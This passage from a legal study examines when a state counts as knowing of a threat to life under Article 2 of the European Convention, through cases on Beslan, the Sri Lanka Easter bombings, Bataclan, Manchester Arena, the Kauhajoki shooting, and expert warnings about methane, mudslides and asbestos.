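The police might also know the 60 schools but not the day, which leaves 60 × 300 = 18,000 school-days, 300 times as many as with the precise threat. If they know the day but not which of the 1,000 schools, 1,000 school-days remain, about 17 times as many. With these numbers, knowing the date narrows the possibilities much more than knowing the district. With 60,000 schools and only ten possible days, knowing the district would narrow them more.

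The authorities can take measures other than posting guards. Telephoning a head teacher takes almost no effort however vague the warning is, and police who know which forest to search can look for thirty armed men there however many schools might be targets. The calculation also assumes that the threat is genuine. If an anonymous caller names a school and an hour, the warning is specific, but the police may still have good reason to think it is a hoax. The *Osman* test requires a "real" risk, so a warning has to be credible as well as precise.

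### Who has to be identifiable

The school days also help with an inconsistency in the judgment about who was at risk. Paragraph 483 refers to the people of School No. 1, while paragraphs 486 and 491 refer to those at schools across the threatened districts.

If paragraph 483 states the rule, Russia should have won, because none of the warnings named School No. 1. Attackers could also prevent the duty from arising by keeping their final choice of building secret. The paragraph makes more sense as the old *Osman* formula, with the victims identified after the attack. The reasoning that decided the case is in the other two paragraphs.

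Those paragraphs need some limit, however, because everyone belongs to a potential target population of some kind, and the Court did not supply one. The earlier judgments it cited for the idea of general protection, on Italy and Greece, were about prisoners who killed people while on leave, on day release or after early release. In those cases nobody could have named the victims in advance, but the state knew who the dangerous person was and had decided to let him out. Before Beslan, the authorities knew little about individual fighters but a good deal about which crowds were in danger and when.

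In both situations the authorities had a manageable number of people or places to watch. A sensible limit would therefore be that the group at risk must be small enough, and confined enough in place and time, for the state to protect it. This interpretation fits the Court's refusal to impose impossible burdens, but the Court has not adopted it. It also leaves open how many schools would have been too many for the state to protect.

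### The Easter bombings in Sri Lanka

Courts outside Strasbourg have judged similar warnings. On Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019, suicide bombers attacked churches and hotels in Sri Lanka and killed nearly 270 people (Francis, 2023, *Sri Lankan court orders ex-leader to pay victims of bombings*). The *Supreme Court Easter Sunday Attacks Judgement* (Supreme Court of Sri Lanka, 2023) contains a detailed chronology of the warnings.

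On 4 April a counterpart in India told Nilantha Jayawardena, the head of the State Intelligence Service, by WhatsApp that Zahran Hashim, who led an Islamist group, and his associates were planning a suicide attack on important churches and had scouted the Indian High Commission. The source confirmed this in writing the next day, and another source sent similar information. On 7 April Jayawardena passed it to the Chief of National Intelligence with the names of six likely attackers and four possible methods, including a suicide bombing and an attack with a truck. The only indication of when the attack would happen was "shortly".

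On the afternoon of 20 April another message arrived. The group was likely to attack on or before 21 April and had reportedly selected eight places, including a church and a hotel. It had already tested a motorcycle loaded with explosives near Hashim's home town.

Jayawardena argued that the first message was only information, and that his service still had to establish who these people were to turn it into intelligence. The judges rejected this because the service had been reporting on the same men for years. It had given the police lists of radicalised people, with 94 names in October 2017 and 129 in January 2019, and Hashim was on both. By 9 April Jayawardena also knew where Hashim was hiding. The judges found "specificity, exactitude and clarity" about the attackers, the methods and the targets.

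The warning of 4 April was less specific than the Beslan intelligence about the date but much more specific about the attackers. "Important churches" could mean a great many buildings, but the warning gave the names of six men whom the police could look for and arrest. The judges blamed the officials for failing to act from 4 April onwards, not only on the last evening. They also noted that Easter was only a few weeks away, which made it an obvious date for an attack on churches.

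The petitioners relied on articles 12(1) and 14(1)(e) of Sri Lanka's constitution, which guarantee equal protection of the law and the freedom to practise a religion. Article 2 does not bind Sri Lanka. To decide whether each official had fallen short, the judges borrowed factors from the law of negligence: how likely and how serious the harm was, whether precautions were affordable and workable, how useful the official's work was to society, and what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A risk that is serious but not yet immediate can meet this test.

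Seven judges gave the ruling on 12 January 2023, according to *A Brief Overview of the Supreme Court Judgment*, a commentary by the law firm D. L. & F. De Saram. They held the former president, Maithripala Sirisena, and four senior officials responsible and ordered them to pay compensation. Sirisena had denied that the intelligence chief had to report to him, but the judges held him liable largely because he had not maintained a system for warnings to reach him.

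### Two French rulings

In France the authorities knew of a dangerous man but had no warning of a particular attack. On 15 March 2012 Mohamed Merah shot dead a uniformed corporal at a cash machine in Montauban, one of seven people he killed that month. The intelligence service in Toulouse had followed him since 2006 because of his contacts with radical Islamists. After he travelled to Afghanistan in late 2010, officers tailed him about forty times and monitored his phone and electronic communications. He went to Pakistan in the summer of 2011, and the domestic intelligence service interviewed him that November. He concealed his intentions, and the officers did not put him under surveillance again.

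The corporal's family sued. According to its *Resume juridique*, the administrative court in Nîmes held in 2016 that an ordinary fault by the intelligence services was enough to make the state liable, and that dropping the surveillance was such a fault. It estimated the lost chance of preventing the death at one third and ordered the state to pay a third of the family's losses. An appeal court in Marseille reversed the ruling in 2017.

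In July 2018 the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, upheld the reversal. It held that the state is liable to victims of terrorism for failures in surveillance only if it has committed a *faute lourde*, a gross fault. The officers had misjudged Merah, but the surveillance had not produced serious enough evidence of a terrorist offence to open a judicial investigation. Given the services' resources and the difficulty of preventing this kind of attack, the court did not consider the misjudgement or the failure to resume surveillance a gross fault.

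In *Mme A. et autres* (2018), victims of the attacks of 13 November 2015 and their relatives sued the French state in the Tribunal administratif de Paris. In August 2015 a Frenchman back from Syria had told the police that Islamic State leaders were talking about attacking a performance venue, among other targets. The applicants argued that the police should have protected the Bataclan concert hall, which had hosted fundraising galas for the Israeli army's welfare work and had been the subject of an earlier tip-off. The tribunal disagreed because nothing indicated that the Bataclan in particular was the target.

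The applicants also argued that the services had known the attackers. Several were in police files, and one had written to his brother that if he returned to France it would be to blow everything up. The tribunal replied that France had files on several thousand people for Islamist radicalism. The attackers had also planned the operation mostly in Syria and Belgium, used encrypted messages and entered France only the day before.

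Names raise a problem similar to the one with school-days. If a list has 3,000 people on it and watching one person around the clock takes 20 officers, to use invented numbers again, the state needs 60,000 officers to watch them all. The police learn much less from a name on a list that long than from a name in a message about a planned attack, which is what the Sri Lankan officials had.

These rulings do not show how the Strasbourg court would have decided, because neither rested on Article 2, and the gross-fault standard resembles the one that the British government proposed in *Osman* and the Court rejected as too rigid. The reasoning about the Bataclan is still hard to reconcile fully with the Beslan judgment, since the Russian authorities also did not know that School No. 1 was the target and still had to protect it. The difference is that the Beslan warning included a date and a few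 districts, while the French police would have had to guard every performance venue in the country indefinitely.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 Salman Abedi killed twenty-two people with a bomb at the end of a concert in Manchester. In March 2023 the Manchester Arena Inquiry reported on whether the attack could have been prevented. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3*, MI5, the domestic security service, had received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi in the months before the bombing and had not shared them with counter-terrorism police. Their content is secret, so outsiders cannot tell how specific they were.

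MI5 had assessed both pieces as unrelated to terrorism. However, one officer told the inquiry that they had thought at the time that one of them might be a pressing national security concern, according to the Irish Examiner's *Manchester Arena bombing ‘might have been prevented’, inquiry finds*. The officer did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write the report that day. Saunders found that this delay contributed to "a significant missed opportunity". He found a realistic possibility that quicker action would have produced intelligence that might have led to the attack being stopped, but he could not say that the attack probably would have been stopped. Public inquiries in Britain do not decide legal liability, so he was not applying Article 2 or any other test of liability.

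More than 300 survivors and relatives then brought claims against the intelligence agencies under Article 2 and the ban on inhuman treatment in Article 3. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Various Claimants v Security Service* (2024) records that both sides accepted the *Osman* wording but disagreed about its reach. The agencies' barrister argued that the claimants needed to stretch it "well beyond" any existing case, so that the authorities would be in breach if they failed to take steps that might have produced further information, which might have led to measures that might have prevented the attack. The claimants' barrister did not accept this reading of the cases and said the tribunal should leave the question for a full hearing.

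In November 2024, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused to extend the time limit for claims against MI5 over the Manchester Arena bombing, and it did not decide whether MI5 had violated Article 2. The normal limit is one year, and the claimants had sued almost seven years after the bombing. The tribunal understood why they had waited for the public inquiry's report, but thought they should have moved faster once it was published, since most of the claims arrived almost a year later.

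The agencies' objection is serious, because each added uncertainty takes the case further from a known risk to life. But if only information already on file counted, a service would benefit from not following up its own leads.

### What the officials had in each case

| Attack | Attackers | Target | Time | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, 2002 | A known movement | Unknown | Unknown | Article 2 | Complaint about prevention dismissed |
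| Beslan, 2004 | A group in a known area | Schools in a few districts | 1 September | Article 2 | Violation |
| Montauban, 2012 | One man, formerly under surveillance | Unknown | Unknown | Gross fault | State not liable |
| Bataclan, 2015 | Several men on file | A performance venue | Unknown | Gross fault | State not liable |
| Manchester, 2017 | One man | Secret or unknown | Secret or unknown | No legal standard in the inquiry | Missed opportunity, later claims out of time |
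| Sri Lanka, 2019 | Six named men | Churches, then eight places | By 21 April, learned the day before | Sri Lankan constitution | President and officials liable |

In both cases that ended in a ruling against the authorities, officials had a type of target and, by the end, a date. In the cases the authorities won, officials had at most some names and a type of target. This fits the idea that a warning has to narrow the danger to something the police can realistically cover. But six cases decided under different standards are weak evidence for a general rule, and the French judges might have ruled for the state even with a more specific warning, because their standard is so demanding.

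### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias is a particular danger in cases about warnings, because the judges know which building the attackers chose and can search the files for anything that mentions it. When the Court cautioned against hindsight in the Beslan judgment, it referred to *Finogenov*, where it was willing to give the authorities some latitude even if some of their decisions later appeared open to doubt.

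In 2009 the French services received indirect information from Egypt about a plan to attack the Bataclan. An investigating judge looked into it and closed the case for lack of evidence years before the attack of November 2015, and the tribunal in the Bataclan case found that nobody had ever established that the plan existed. The tip looks astonishingly precise in hindsight, but a lawyer who goes through the files after an attack has no reason to look for similar tips about halls that nobody attacked.

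A judge can guard against hindsight by asking how many comparable warnings officials had at the time and what became of them. The Paris tribunal did something similar when it compared the attackers' files with the several thousand others. The Strasbourg court did not discuss false alarms in the Beslan case, and it would be useful to know how often the North Ossetian police had received warnings like the telex of 18 August. A judge can also rely on what officials wrote before the attack, as the Strasbourg court did in Beslan.

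Official records can mislead in the state's favour too. If Saunders had relied on MI5's assessment that neither piece of intelligence concerned terrorism, he would have missed what the officer had thought at the time. He did not think the assessments gave an accurate picture, said that internal reviews presented by corporate representatives were not enough in this case, and questioned the officers themselves. The warning against hindsight is a reason to reconstruct carefully what officials knew, but it does not require a court to accept their own account.

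The Sri Lankan judges were the least cautious. They wrote of the "writing on the wall" and said the country would have been spared the killings if officials had done their duty. Their finding that officials had a clear warning is solid, because the messages of 4 and 20 April came before the bombings and named the right people. It is much less certain that the police would have stopped every bomber if officials had acted.

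## When information counts as the state's knowledge

A state has no mind, so when the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had advance information about an attack on a school, it meant that certain officials had written or received certain telexes, and that it was fair to treat Russia as warned. The Court asks whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of the danger. Stoyanova analysed this phrase in a 2020 article and a 2023 book, and finds that "ought to have known" has remained unclear.

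### A standard close to negligence

International law often disregards what a state knew or intended. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up articles on state responsibility that define a breach by comparing what a state did with what the rule required. Stoyanova explains that this avoids having to identify and prove an organisation's state of mind. But the comparison is hard when a state did nothing, because there may be no rule that spells out what it should have done. Whether it should have acted then depends partly on what it knew.

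Her example is the *Corfu Channel* case, decided in 1949 by the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. Britain had sued Albania after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The judges held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that the mines were there and did nothing to warn other countries. A government does not automatically know about everything that happens on its territory. But Britain could hardly have searched Albania's files, and the judges held that a government's exclusive control over its territory affects how others can prove what it knew.

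Stoyanova concludes that the standard under Article 2 is negligence, which judges measure by what they could expect of a diligent state. She points out that the gross-negligence test, which the Court rejected in *Osman*, would have greatly reduced the situations in which a state has to protect anyone. The Court rejected that test both for officials who fail to see a danger and for those who see it and do nothing. A police force can therefore breach Article 2 by misreading a warning through ordinary carelessness.

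Individual officials' understanding can still be important evidence. *Nencheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2013) concerned severely disabled children who died in an institution during the winter. The Court noted that the director and the local mayor had told senior officials at the Social Ministry about the conditions there.

### How judges infer what a state knew

The Court often does not say whether a state knew of a danger or only should have known. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed people living nearby, the Court first said that the authorities could not possibly have been unaware of the danger, then concluded that they "knew or ought to have known" of it. Stoyanova thinks some blurring is inevitable. A state has no awareness of its own, so a finding that it knew is always an inference, and the inference includes a judgment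 about what it should have noticed.

The Court has drawn this inference from regulations, official reports, letters between institutions and even permits. In *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016), a child drowned in a water-filled pit on a building site. The government said it could not have foreseen the accident because work had only recently started, but the Court replied that the authorities could be assumed to know about the construction because they had issued a permit. The permit proves only that officials knew about the site. To conclude that they knew about the pit, the Court had to decide what inspectors should have been doing.

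Stoyanova distinguishes three meanings that "ought to have known" could have, although the Court does not separate them:

- Science at the time made the danger foreseeable.
- The authorities would have recognised the danger if they had done their job, which may include making enquiries.
- The information that the authorities already had showed the danger.

The meanings of "knowledge" are listed from the one that demands the most of the state to the one that demands the least. Russia lost the Beslan case because of information its officials already had, so it would have lost under any of these meanings.

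Stoyanova also argues that judges mix the question of knowledge with whether a duty to act would burden the state unfairly and whether its inaction was closely enough connected to the harm. For example, a judge who thinks the police cannot be expected to monitor every website will probably say they could not have known about a threat on one of them, even though a search would have found it in seconds. Knowledge also affects causation, because it is much easier to connect a death with officials' failure to act if they knew who was about to be killed.

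She would prefer judges to keep the three questions separate, which would also help governments. A government that loses such a case needs to know whether it lost because it ignored information, failed to collect it, or neglected an easy precaution.

### The Kauhajoki school shooting

The Court has been inconsistent about how immediate a risk to life must be for the preventive duty to apply. In the Turkish rubbish tip case, it considered the risk immediate well before May 1991, although the explosion came in April 1993. In *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019), about a psychiatric patient's suicide, it looked only at the last days before his death and found no immediate risk. A dissenting judge objected that he had attempted suicide 26 days earlier. The Court dealt with information that falls short of this threshold in a case about a school shooting in Finland.

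On 23 September 2008, a 22-year-old student killed nine students and a teacher at a vocational institute in Kauhajoki, and then himself. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), he had applied for a gun licence that June. He told the police that he wanted to practise precision shooting and had already practised with his father's gun, but the family had no gun. A detective chief inspector interviewed him and granted the permit on 7 August. By then the student had seen a psychologist about panic attacks and fits of aggression, but the police had no record of this.

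On Friday 19 September, a cleaner at a high school about a kilometre from the institute saw a lit grave candle nearby. One of the two people she told later found three videos online of the student firing a gun at a shooting range, as well as pictures of him holding a handgun and texts in English about war and dying. The police received this material the same day.

Several officers watched the videos. They found that he had used the same pseudonym to join an online group named after a documentary on the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School. He had called the documentary "entertainment at its best". His clothes and gestures seemed to imitate those of the gunman in a Finnish school killing less than a year earlier, and several officers began to suspect that he might do the same. The chief inspector was off duty, so they asked his replacement for permission to seize the gun temporarily and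 got it at 3.40 p.m. When they went to find the student about ten minutes later, he had already left for the weekend.

The chief inspector heard about this at a social event on Saturday. On Monday he watched the videos himself and called the student in for an interview that lasted about a quarter of an hour. The student explained that the English texts were song lyrics. The inspector gave him a verbal warning and let him keep the gun. The attack began at 10.42 the next morning.

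In 2011, a Finnish appeal court convicted the inspector of negligent breach of official duty. It reasoned that temporary seizure was a precaution with a low threshold, and that the owner's disturbing behaviour involving the weapon was enough to meet it. But the court did not hold the inspector responsible for the deaths, because he had no concrete grounds to suspect a murderous attack. It punished him with a warning. The court also rejected the families' claims against the state, and nineteen relatives of the victims complained to Strasbourg.

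### What the Court decided about Kauhajoki

The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the Finnish judges that the police neither knew nor ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. It saw a substantial difference between "cryptic postings" that contained no threats and the indiscriminate killing of people at a specific place. The preventive duty therefore did not arise.

This conclusion is debatable, because several officers had suspected exactly what later happened. The appeal court noted that the officers had disagreed about the risk, and thought that the shock of the killings might have affected their testimony. But they had asked to seize the gun four days before the shooting, so hindsight cannot explain that request. The Court relied on what officials themselves had concluded before the attack in the Beslan case, but in the Finnish case it accepted the more reassuring view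 of the senior officer who made the final decision.

The Court then turned to a separate duty of diligence, which arises because any misuse of a gun can kill and the state decides who may own one. The authorities have to intervene when they are "alerted to facts that give rise to concrete suspicions" about whether an owner still meets the requirements. The student's postings cast doubt on whether he could safely have a gun. The police had the power to take it and had considered doing so, and taking it would not have interfered much with his other rights. The Court held that they had breached this duty. The vote was six to one, according to Asianajajaliitto's *EIT* (2020), a notice from the Finnish Bar Association.

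This duty falls somewhere between the preventive duty and the framework duty. It concerned one man's gun, and the Court found nothing wrong with Finland's gun laws. But the police did not need to know that an attack was close or who the victims might be, because doubts about the owner were enough to require a modest precaution.

The judgment's findings on how the breach was connected to the deaths are hard to reconcile. The Court accepted the Finnish finding that leaving the student his gun could not be held causally relevant to the killings. It treated its own finding as a separate matter and asked whether reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome". In awarding compensation, however, it found a sufficient causal link between the violation and one applicant's loss of financial support from his mother, who died in the attack. It awarded him 31,571.97 euros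 for this loss, in addition to 30,000 euros for each household.

In Stoyanova's reading, the inherent danger of firearms appears to have been the only basis for holding Finland responsible, since both causation and state knowledge were missing. This slightly understates what the state knew, because the police had seen the gunman's postings. They did not know of a planned attack, but they had reason to doubt that he should keep the gun.

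Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter, thought the case should have ended once the Court found no known real and immediate risk. He accused the majority of devising a new rule with hindsight. He noted that the student, unlike the released prisoners in the earlier Italian cases, was not in the state's charge and had not already been found dangerous. He also observed that terrorists increasingly attack with vehicles, which also require licences.

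The majority's best answer is that Finnish law already expected the police to take the gun. Seizing it would also have imposed little burden and could have been reversed. But relying on Finnish law makes it uncertain how the duty would apply in a country whose law sets a higher threshold. Human Rights Watch's *European Court's School Shooting Ruling and Its Wider Implications* (2020) described the case as only the Court's second on deadly violence at an educational institution and argued that it should have influence beyond Europe.

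### Information held by one agency

In the Beslan case, the Court treated the authorities as a single body, so what the ministries knew counted against Russia even though the local police had not fully understood the threat.

In the Finnish case, by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights assessed the risk from what the local police knew. Police in another part of the country had heard that the future gunman planned a shooting at his previous school in 2002, but the officers in Kauhajoki learned of this only several hours after the killings. Police forces did not share records nationwide of past threats that had not led to criminal proceedings, and the Court refused to treat this as a deficiency in Finland's rules.

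On 19 September, another member of the public reported the postings to the police in a neighbouring town, but that report also failed to reach the officers on the case. The Court mentioned this in its account of the facts but did not say whether the report counted as the state's knowledge. It probably made no difference, since the Kauhajoki police already had the same postings.

A state therefore does not know everything its officials know, at least for the purposes of Article 2. The two judgments are compatible if the test is whether the agency with the information had good reason to pass it on, though the Court has not formulated such a test. The North Ossetian ministry had a current warning about places that its own stations policed. The Finnish force had a six-year-old report about a teenager, and the appeal court had no evidence of how serious it was. If police had to send every such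 report to every station, they would collect a huge amount of information about people who had not been charged with anything.

A case in which two agencies each held half of a warning would be harder to decide. If one knew the date of an attack and the other knew the target, and neither knew what the other had, no official could recognise the danger. The Beslan judgment criticised Russia for having no single body to evaluate the threat, which suggests that a state could be at fault for failing to bring such information together. But Russia already knew that an attack was coming. Requiring every state to combine all its files in case they reveal an attack would extend that reasoning considerably.

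### When the authorities must look for more

Paragraph 486 of the Beslan judgment is weak authority for a general duty to gather intelligence. The European Court of Human Rights noted the experts' view that further information about the targets should have been available from covert sources and intelligence operations. But the next sentence begins with "In any event", and the Court went on to hold that the threat already required protection for every school in the districts concerned. The finding therefore did not depend on anything that Russia could have discovered by trying harder.

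Cases about violence in the home provide stronger support. In *D.P. and J.C. v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a local authority had not known that a stepfather was sexually abusing two children. According to Stoyanova, the Court held that the state could still be responsible under Article 3's ban on inhuman treatment if the authority would have discovered the abuse by making reasonable enquiries. In *Talpis v. Italy* (2017), the majority could not say conclusively that a victim of domestic violence was in imminent danger, but it held that the authorities should have assessed the risk. Judge Robert Spano was sceptical of treating a failure to investigate as knowledge. Stoyanova thinks *Kurt v. Austria* has since settled the point in favour of a duty to assess the risk.

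Without a duty to enquire, an authority could use its own failure to ask questions as an excuse. However, enquiries cost money and can intrude on people's lives. The families in the Finnish case argued that the police should have obtained the student's medical records and the records of his discharge from military service for mental health problems. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It reasoned that patients may avoid treatment if they cannot trust that their records will stay confidential, so the police must have concrete reasons at the time for seeking access. The Court also could not tell whether the records would have changed the assessment of the risk.

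The Court might have examined more closely whether the police could have asked for the gun owner's health information. Finnish law already allowed them to request it if they had reason to suspect that an owner no longer met the conditions for a licence. The Court held that the postings raised such doubts, so the police arguably had grounds to ask. Finland widened the authorities' access to health and conscription records in 2011.

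### Warnings addressed to everyone

The European Court of Human Rights based its finding on when the police "had become aware" of the student's postings, which happened only after a member of the public brought them to the police. It did not treat the police as having known about his comment on the Columbine documentary from 18 August, when it went online, more than a month before the attack.

For the preventive duty, a published threat probably counts as known to the state only once it reaches someone whose job is to deal with it, or once that person has a reason to look for it. If everything public counted as known, the police would have to read the whole internet, which would be impossible and oppressive.

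A widely known danger is not enough either. *Sakine Epözdemir and Others v. Turkey* (2015) concerned the murder of a lawyer for a pro-Kurdish party during a wave of killings by unknown perpetrators. Stoyanova reports that the Court found no violation because the authorities did not know that this lawyer in particular was at risk. Two judges dissented on this point because they thought the authorities should have recognised from the climate of terror that members of the targeted group needed protection.

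Public knowledge counts for more under the framework duty, because the state only needs to be aware of a general problem, and the Court may infer that awareness from published research. Governments can also weaken their own case by arguing that a danger was common knowledge. In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), about exposure to asbestos, the government argued that anyone in such a workplace would have been fully aware of the hazards. The Court replied that this contrasted starkly with the government's claim that it, the employer, had long been unaware of them.

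### Information held only by a company

None of these judgments decides what happens if a company knows of a danger and tells no official. This could easily happen with an AI developer, whose systems may receive messages the police have never seen about a planned attack.

When a private party kills, a state is responsible only for its own omissions, so a company's knowledge should not automatically count as the state's. For example, if the friend who filmed the Finnish student at the shooting range had guessed what the student was planning, that would not have meant the Finnish state knew.

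However, the state may have a duty to find out. Stoyanova notes that judges expect the authorities to continuously monitor inherently dangerous activities. If a factory's instruments record a gas leak for months and the safety inspector never asks to see the readings, a court could reasonably say that the state ought to have known. The Court has also held that rules on dangerous activities must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and must require those involved to take practical safety measures. A lawyer could argue by analogy that the state must require some companies to report serious threats to life, and that a state without such a rule breaches the framework duty even if no official knew of the particular threat.

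This argument has two weak points. The first is that running an online service may not be a dangerous activity in the same sense as owning guns or operating a factory. As Judge Eicke pointed out in the Finnish case, the Court has not finally decided even whether driving a car is "particularly dangerous". The second is confidentiality. If the police cannot routinely read a gun owner's medical records, it is hard to see why Article 2 would require companies to search every customer's messages and report what they find. A rule limited to threats that a company has already noticed and considers serious would be much easier to defend.

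It would also be hard to prove what the company knew. Applicants normally have to show that the state knew of a danger, but the Court can ask the government for an explanation when only officials have the relevant facts. When a company has them, the government may know no more than the victims. In *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), an Article 8 (right to private life) case about pollution from a steel plant, the Court required the state to justify the situation with "detailed and rigorous data". A government would find that difficult if it had never asked the operator for its data.

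## Expert and scientific warnings as a source of knowledge

For more than a decade before it decided the Beslan case, the European Court of Human Rights had been holding governments responsible for failing to act on expert warnings. The warnings came from engineers, geologists, doctors and members of parliament, and almost all concerned dangerous places or substances. They resemble published warnings about AI more closely than a police telex does, so it matters how the Court treated them, especially whether a government must have received a warning or only had access to it.

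### Reports that officials received

According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), four districts of Istanbul began dumping household waste on a hillside in the early 1970s, when the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away. By 1991 a slum had spread to within fifty metres of the dump.

The warning came from experts appointed by a local court in April 1991, at the request of Ümraniye District Council, which was preparing to sue the city council and the other three districts. The experts were a professor of environmental engineering, a land registry official and a forensic doctor. On 7 May they reported that no wall or fence separated the tip from the houses and that about twenty contagious diseases might spread. They also said that rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when it mixes with air in certain proportions, and that the tip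 had no means of preventing an explosion. They added "May God preserve us" because people lived so close.

The four councils received the report on 27 May, and the provincial governor and the prime minister's Environment Office had it by 18 June. The Environment Office urged the city to remedy the problems. Three of the councils instead asked the court to set the report aside because the experts had drawn it up without their knowledge, then let the proceedings lapse. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to stop the dumping, and the city opposed that too. Ümraniye then announced that it would allow no more dumping from 15 May 1993. On 28 April, almost two years after the report, the methane exploded, refuse buried about ten houses, and thirty-nine people died. A month later Ümraniye District Council told the press, "We knew it and were expecting it."

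The Turkish government argued that the report had never counted as evidence in Turkish law and that the danger had not been immediate. The Court regarded the attempts to set the report aside as a conflict of powers between authorities, or even delaying tactics. Nobody had declared the report invalid, and every later investigation confirmed it. The Court found that the authorities must have known of the danger, partly because the departments in charge of the tip had to follow Turkey's specific regulations on methane, and partly because the report had reached other authorities by 27 May 1991. Even two judges who had dissented from an earlier judgment in the case agreed that, given the report, both mayors knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk (Türmen and Maruste, in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Türmen and Maruste*).

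The Court considered that a gas-extraction system could have been effective without excessive cost. It also blamed the lack of a coherent system of supervision and noted that the government had not shown that anyone had told the residents of the danger. The government said the residents had chosen to build there illegally, but the authorities had tolerated the houses for years and collected council tax on them.

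Four years later the Court decided a case about Tyrnauz, a Russian mining town of about 25,000 people near Mount Elbrus, where mudslides come down the rivers almost every year. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), a mudslide in August 1999 wrecked a dam that the local authorities had put into operation earlier that year. Four warnings followed:

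- On 30 August 1999 the Mountain Institute, a state agency that monitored natural hazards at high altitude, told the president of the republic of Kabardino-Balkaria that the disaster might recur on a larger scale. It asked for radio posts in the upper valley.
- On 17 January 2000 the institute wrote to the republic's prime minister that rebuilding the dam seemed unfeasible. To avoid casualties, observers had to watch the river from 15 June to 15 September. The institute asked for 100,000 roubles, about 4,000 euros at the rate the Court used.
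- On 7 March 2000 the head of the district administration wrote to the prime minister that another mudslide might overflow the partly blocked channel, "with record financial losses and, probably, casualties".
- On 7 July 2000 the institute's staff repeated the request for observation posts in person at the republic's disaster relief ministry.

Nobody set up the posts. Eleven days after that meeting, a mudslide hit the town late in the evening. Residents went home the next morning, and that afternoon a stronger one destroyed the dam and part of a nine-storey block of flats. The official death toll was eight. In December 2000 the district administration stated in writing that it had received no warning of a mudslide in the previous two years, although its head had written the letter of 7 March.

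The government called the disaster an act of God. A Russian court had pointed out that the dam was designed for a flow of 500 cubic metres per second, and the actual flow was 2,000. The Court replied, in effect, that this was irrelevant, because the authorities knew that any mudslide could devastate the town while its defences were in such disrepair. An observer with a radio could have given warning of a mudslide of any size. The Court accepted that states have more latitude in choosing measures against natural hazards than against man-made ones, but the authorities had taken no measures at all before the disaster.

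The judges found a causal link between these failings and the death of Vladimir Budayev, who was helping his parents-in-law escape when the block collapsed. They rejected the complaint about the lost homes, partly because it was unclear how far a well-maintained dam would have protected the buildings. The distinction is sensible because an early warning lets people leave but does not save their flats.

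### Research that nobody sent to the government

*Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned shipyard workers who could not point to a letter like those from the Mountain Institute. They had repaired ships at Malta Drydocks, a state-owned company, where they broke asbestos insulation off machinery and replaced it with new asbestos. One of them, Mr Attard, worked there from 1959 to 1974 and died in 2006, aged sixty-one, of mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos.

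The government said that the dangers of asbestos had become prominent internationally only in the late 1970s and that it had legislated in 1987. Since Attard had left the yard in 1974, his family's case depended on whether the government ought to have known of the dangers by the early 1970s. The applicants submitted a 24-page list of publications on the hazards of asbestos, the earliest from 1912. The government objected that nobody had proved these were available to it or to Maltese doctors.

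The Court did not ask for that proof. It noted that researchers had published hundreds of articles on the subject since 1930, many of them in reputable British medical journals. Malta modelled its medical degree on the British one, and many graduates went on to study in England and Scotland. The Court therefore found it "inconceivable" that nobody in Malta had access to the research. At the very least, the Superintendent of Public Health did, and Maltese law required that officer to keep up with such developments and advise the government. The government could have produced a signed statement from a medical expert that the profession had been unaware of the danger, but it did not. The Court also relied on a 1989 Maltese judgment that held the shipyard responsible for the death of another worker, Paul Pellicano, from asbestosis in 1979.

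The Court treated public research as state knowledge because of the Superintendent's job. The Finnish police had no reason to look for the gunman's online comment until somebody alerted them, but the Maltese government employed someone to follow medical research. The Court arguably read a lot into that office, because the ordinance it quoted calls the officer the government's chief adviser on public health and does not mention research. But it is hard to see how anyone could advise on public health without following the research.

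The judges also refused to treat the lack of international agreement as a sign that the danger was unknown. The International Labour Organisation adopted its asbestos convention only in 1986, and Malta never ratified it. The Court observed that such texts follow years of preparation and a search for consensus, and that economic interests had made the harm hard to acknowledge. Only thirty-five countries had ratified the convention by 2014, though the dangers were known by then.

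After finding that the government ought to have known of the danger, the Court examined the government's response. The 1987 regulations did not mention asbestos, and nobody appears to have enforced them. The government passed laws with practical safeguards only in 2003 and 2006, when the workers were leaving or had already left. The only practical measure it had taken was to hand out masks, and experts had told the Maltese court in the Pellicano case that these were inadequate. The Court found a violation of Article 2 for Attard's family. The surviving workers had damaged lungs, but their conditions were not life-threatening, so the Court found a violation of Article 8 for them.

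Of these judgments, *Brincat* comes closest to dealing with a general warning, a statement that a technology or activity could cause mass death, with no particular event, actor or date. An important difference is that the Maltese state was the workers' employer as well as their government, and it knew exactly who was breathing in the dust.

### Suspicion before proof

A suspected link is not enough for research to count as a warning. In *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom*, the applicant had leukaemia, and her father had served on Christmas Island during British nuclear tests before she was born. The Court found no violation. Experts had not established that a father's exposure to radiation causes leukaemia in a child conceived later, so the authorities could not have been expected to warn her parents in the late 1960s.

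The European Court of Human Rights was more willing to act on incomplete evidence in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups, businesses and residents had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste, much of it hazardous, in part of Campania, the region around Naples. The area, known as the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), covers ninety municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants.

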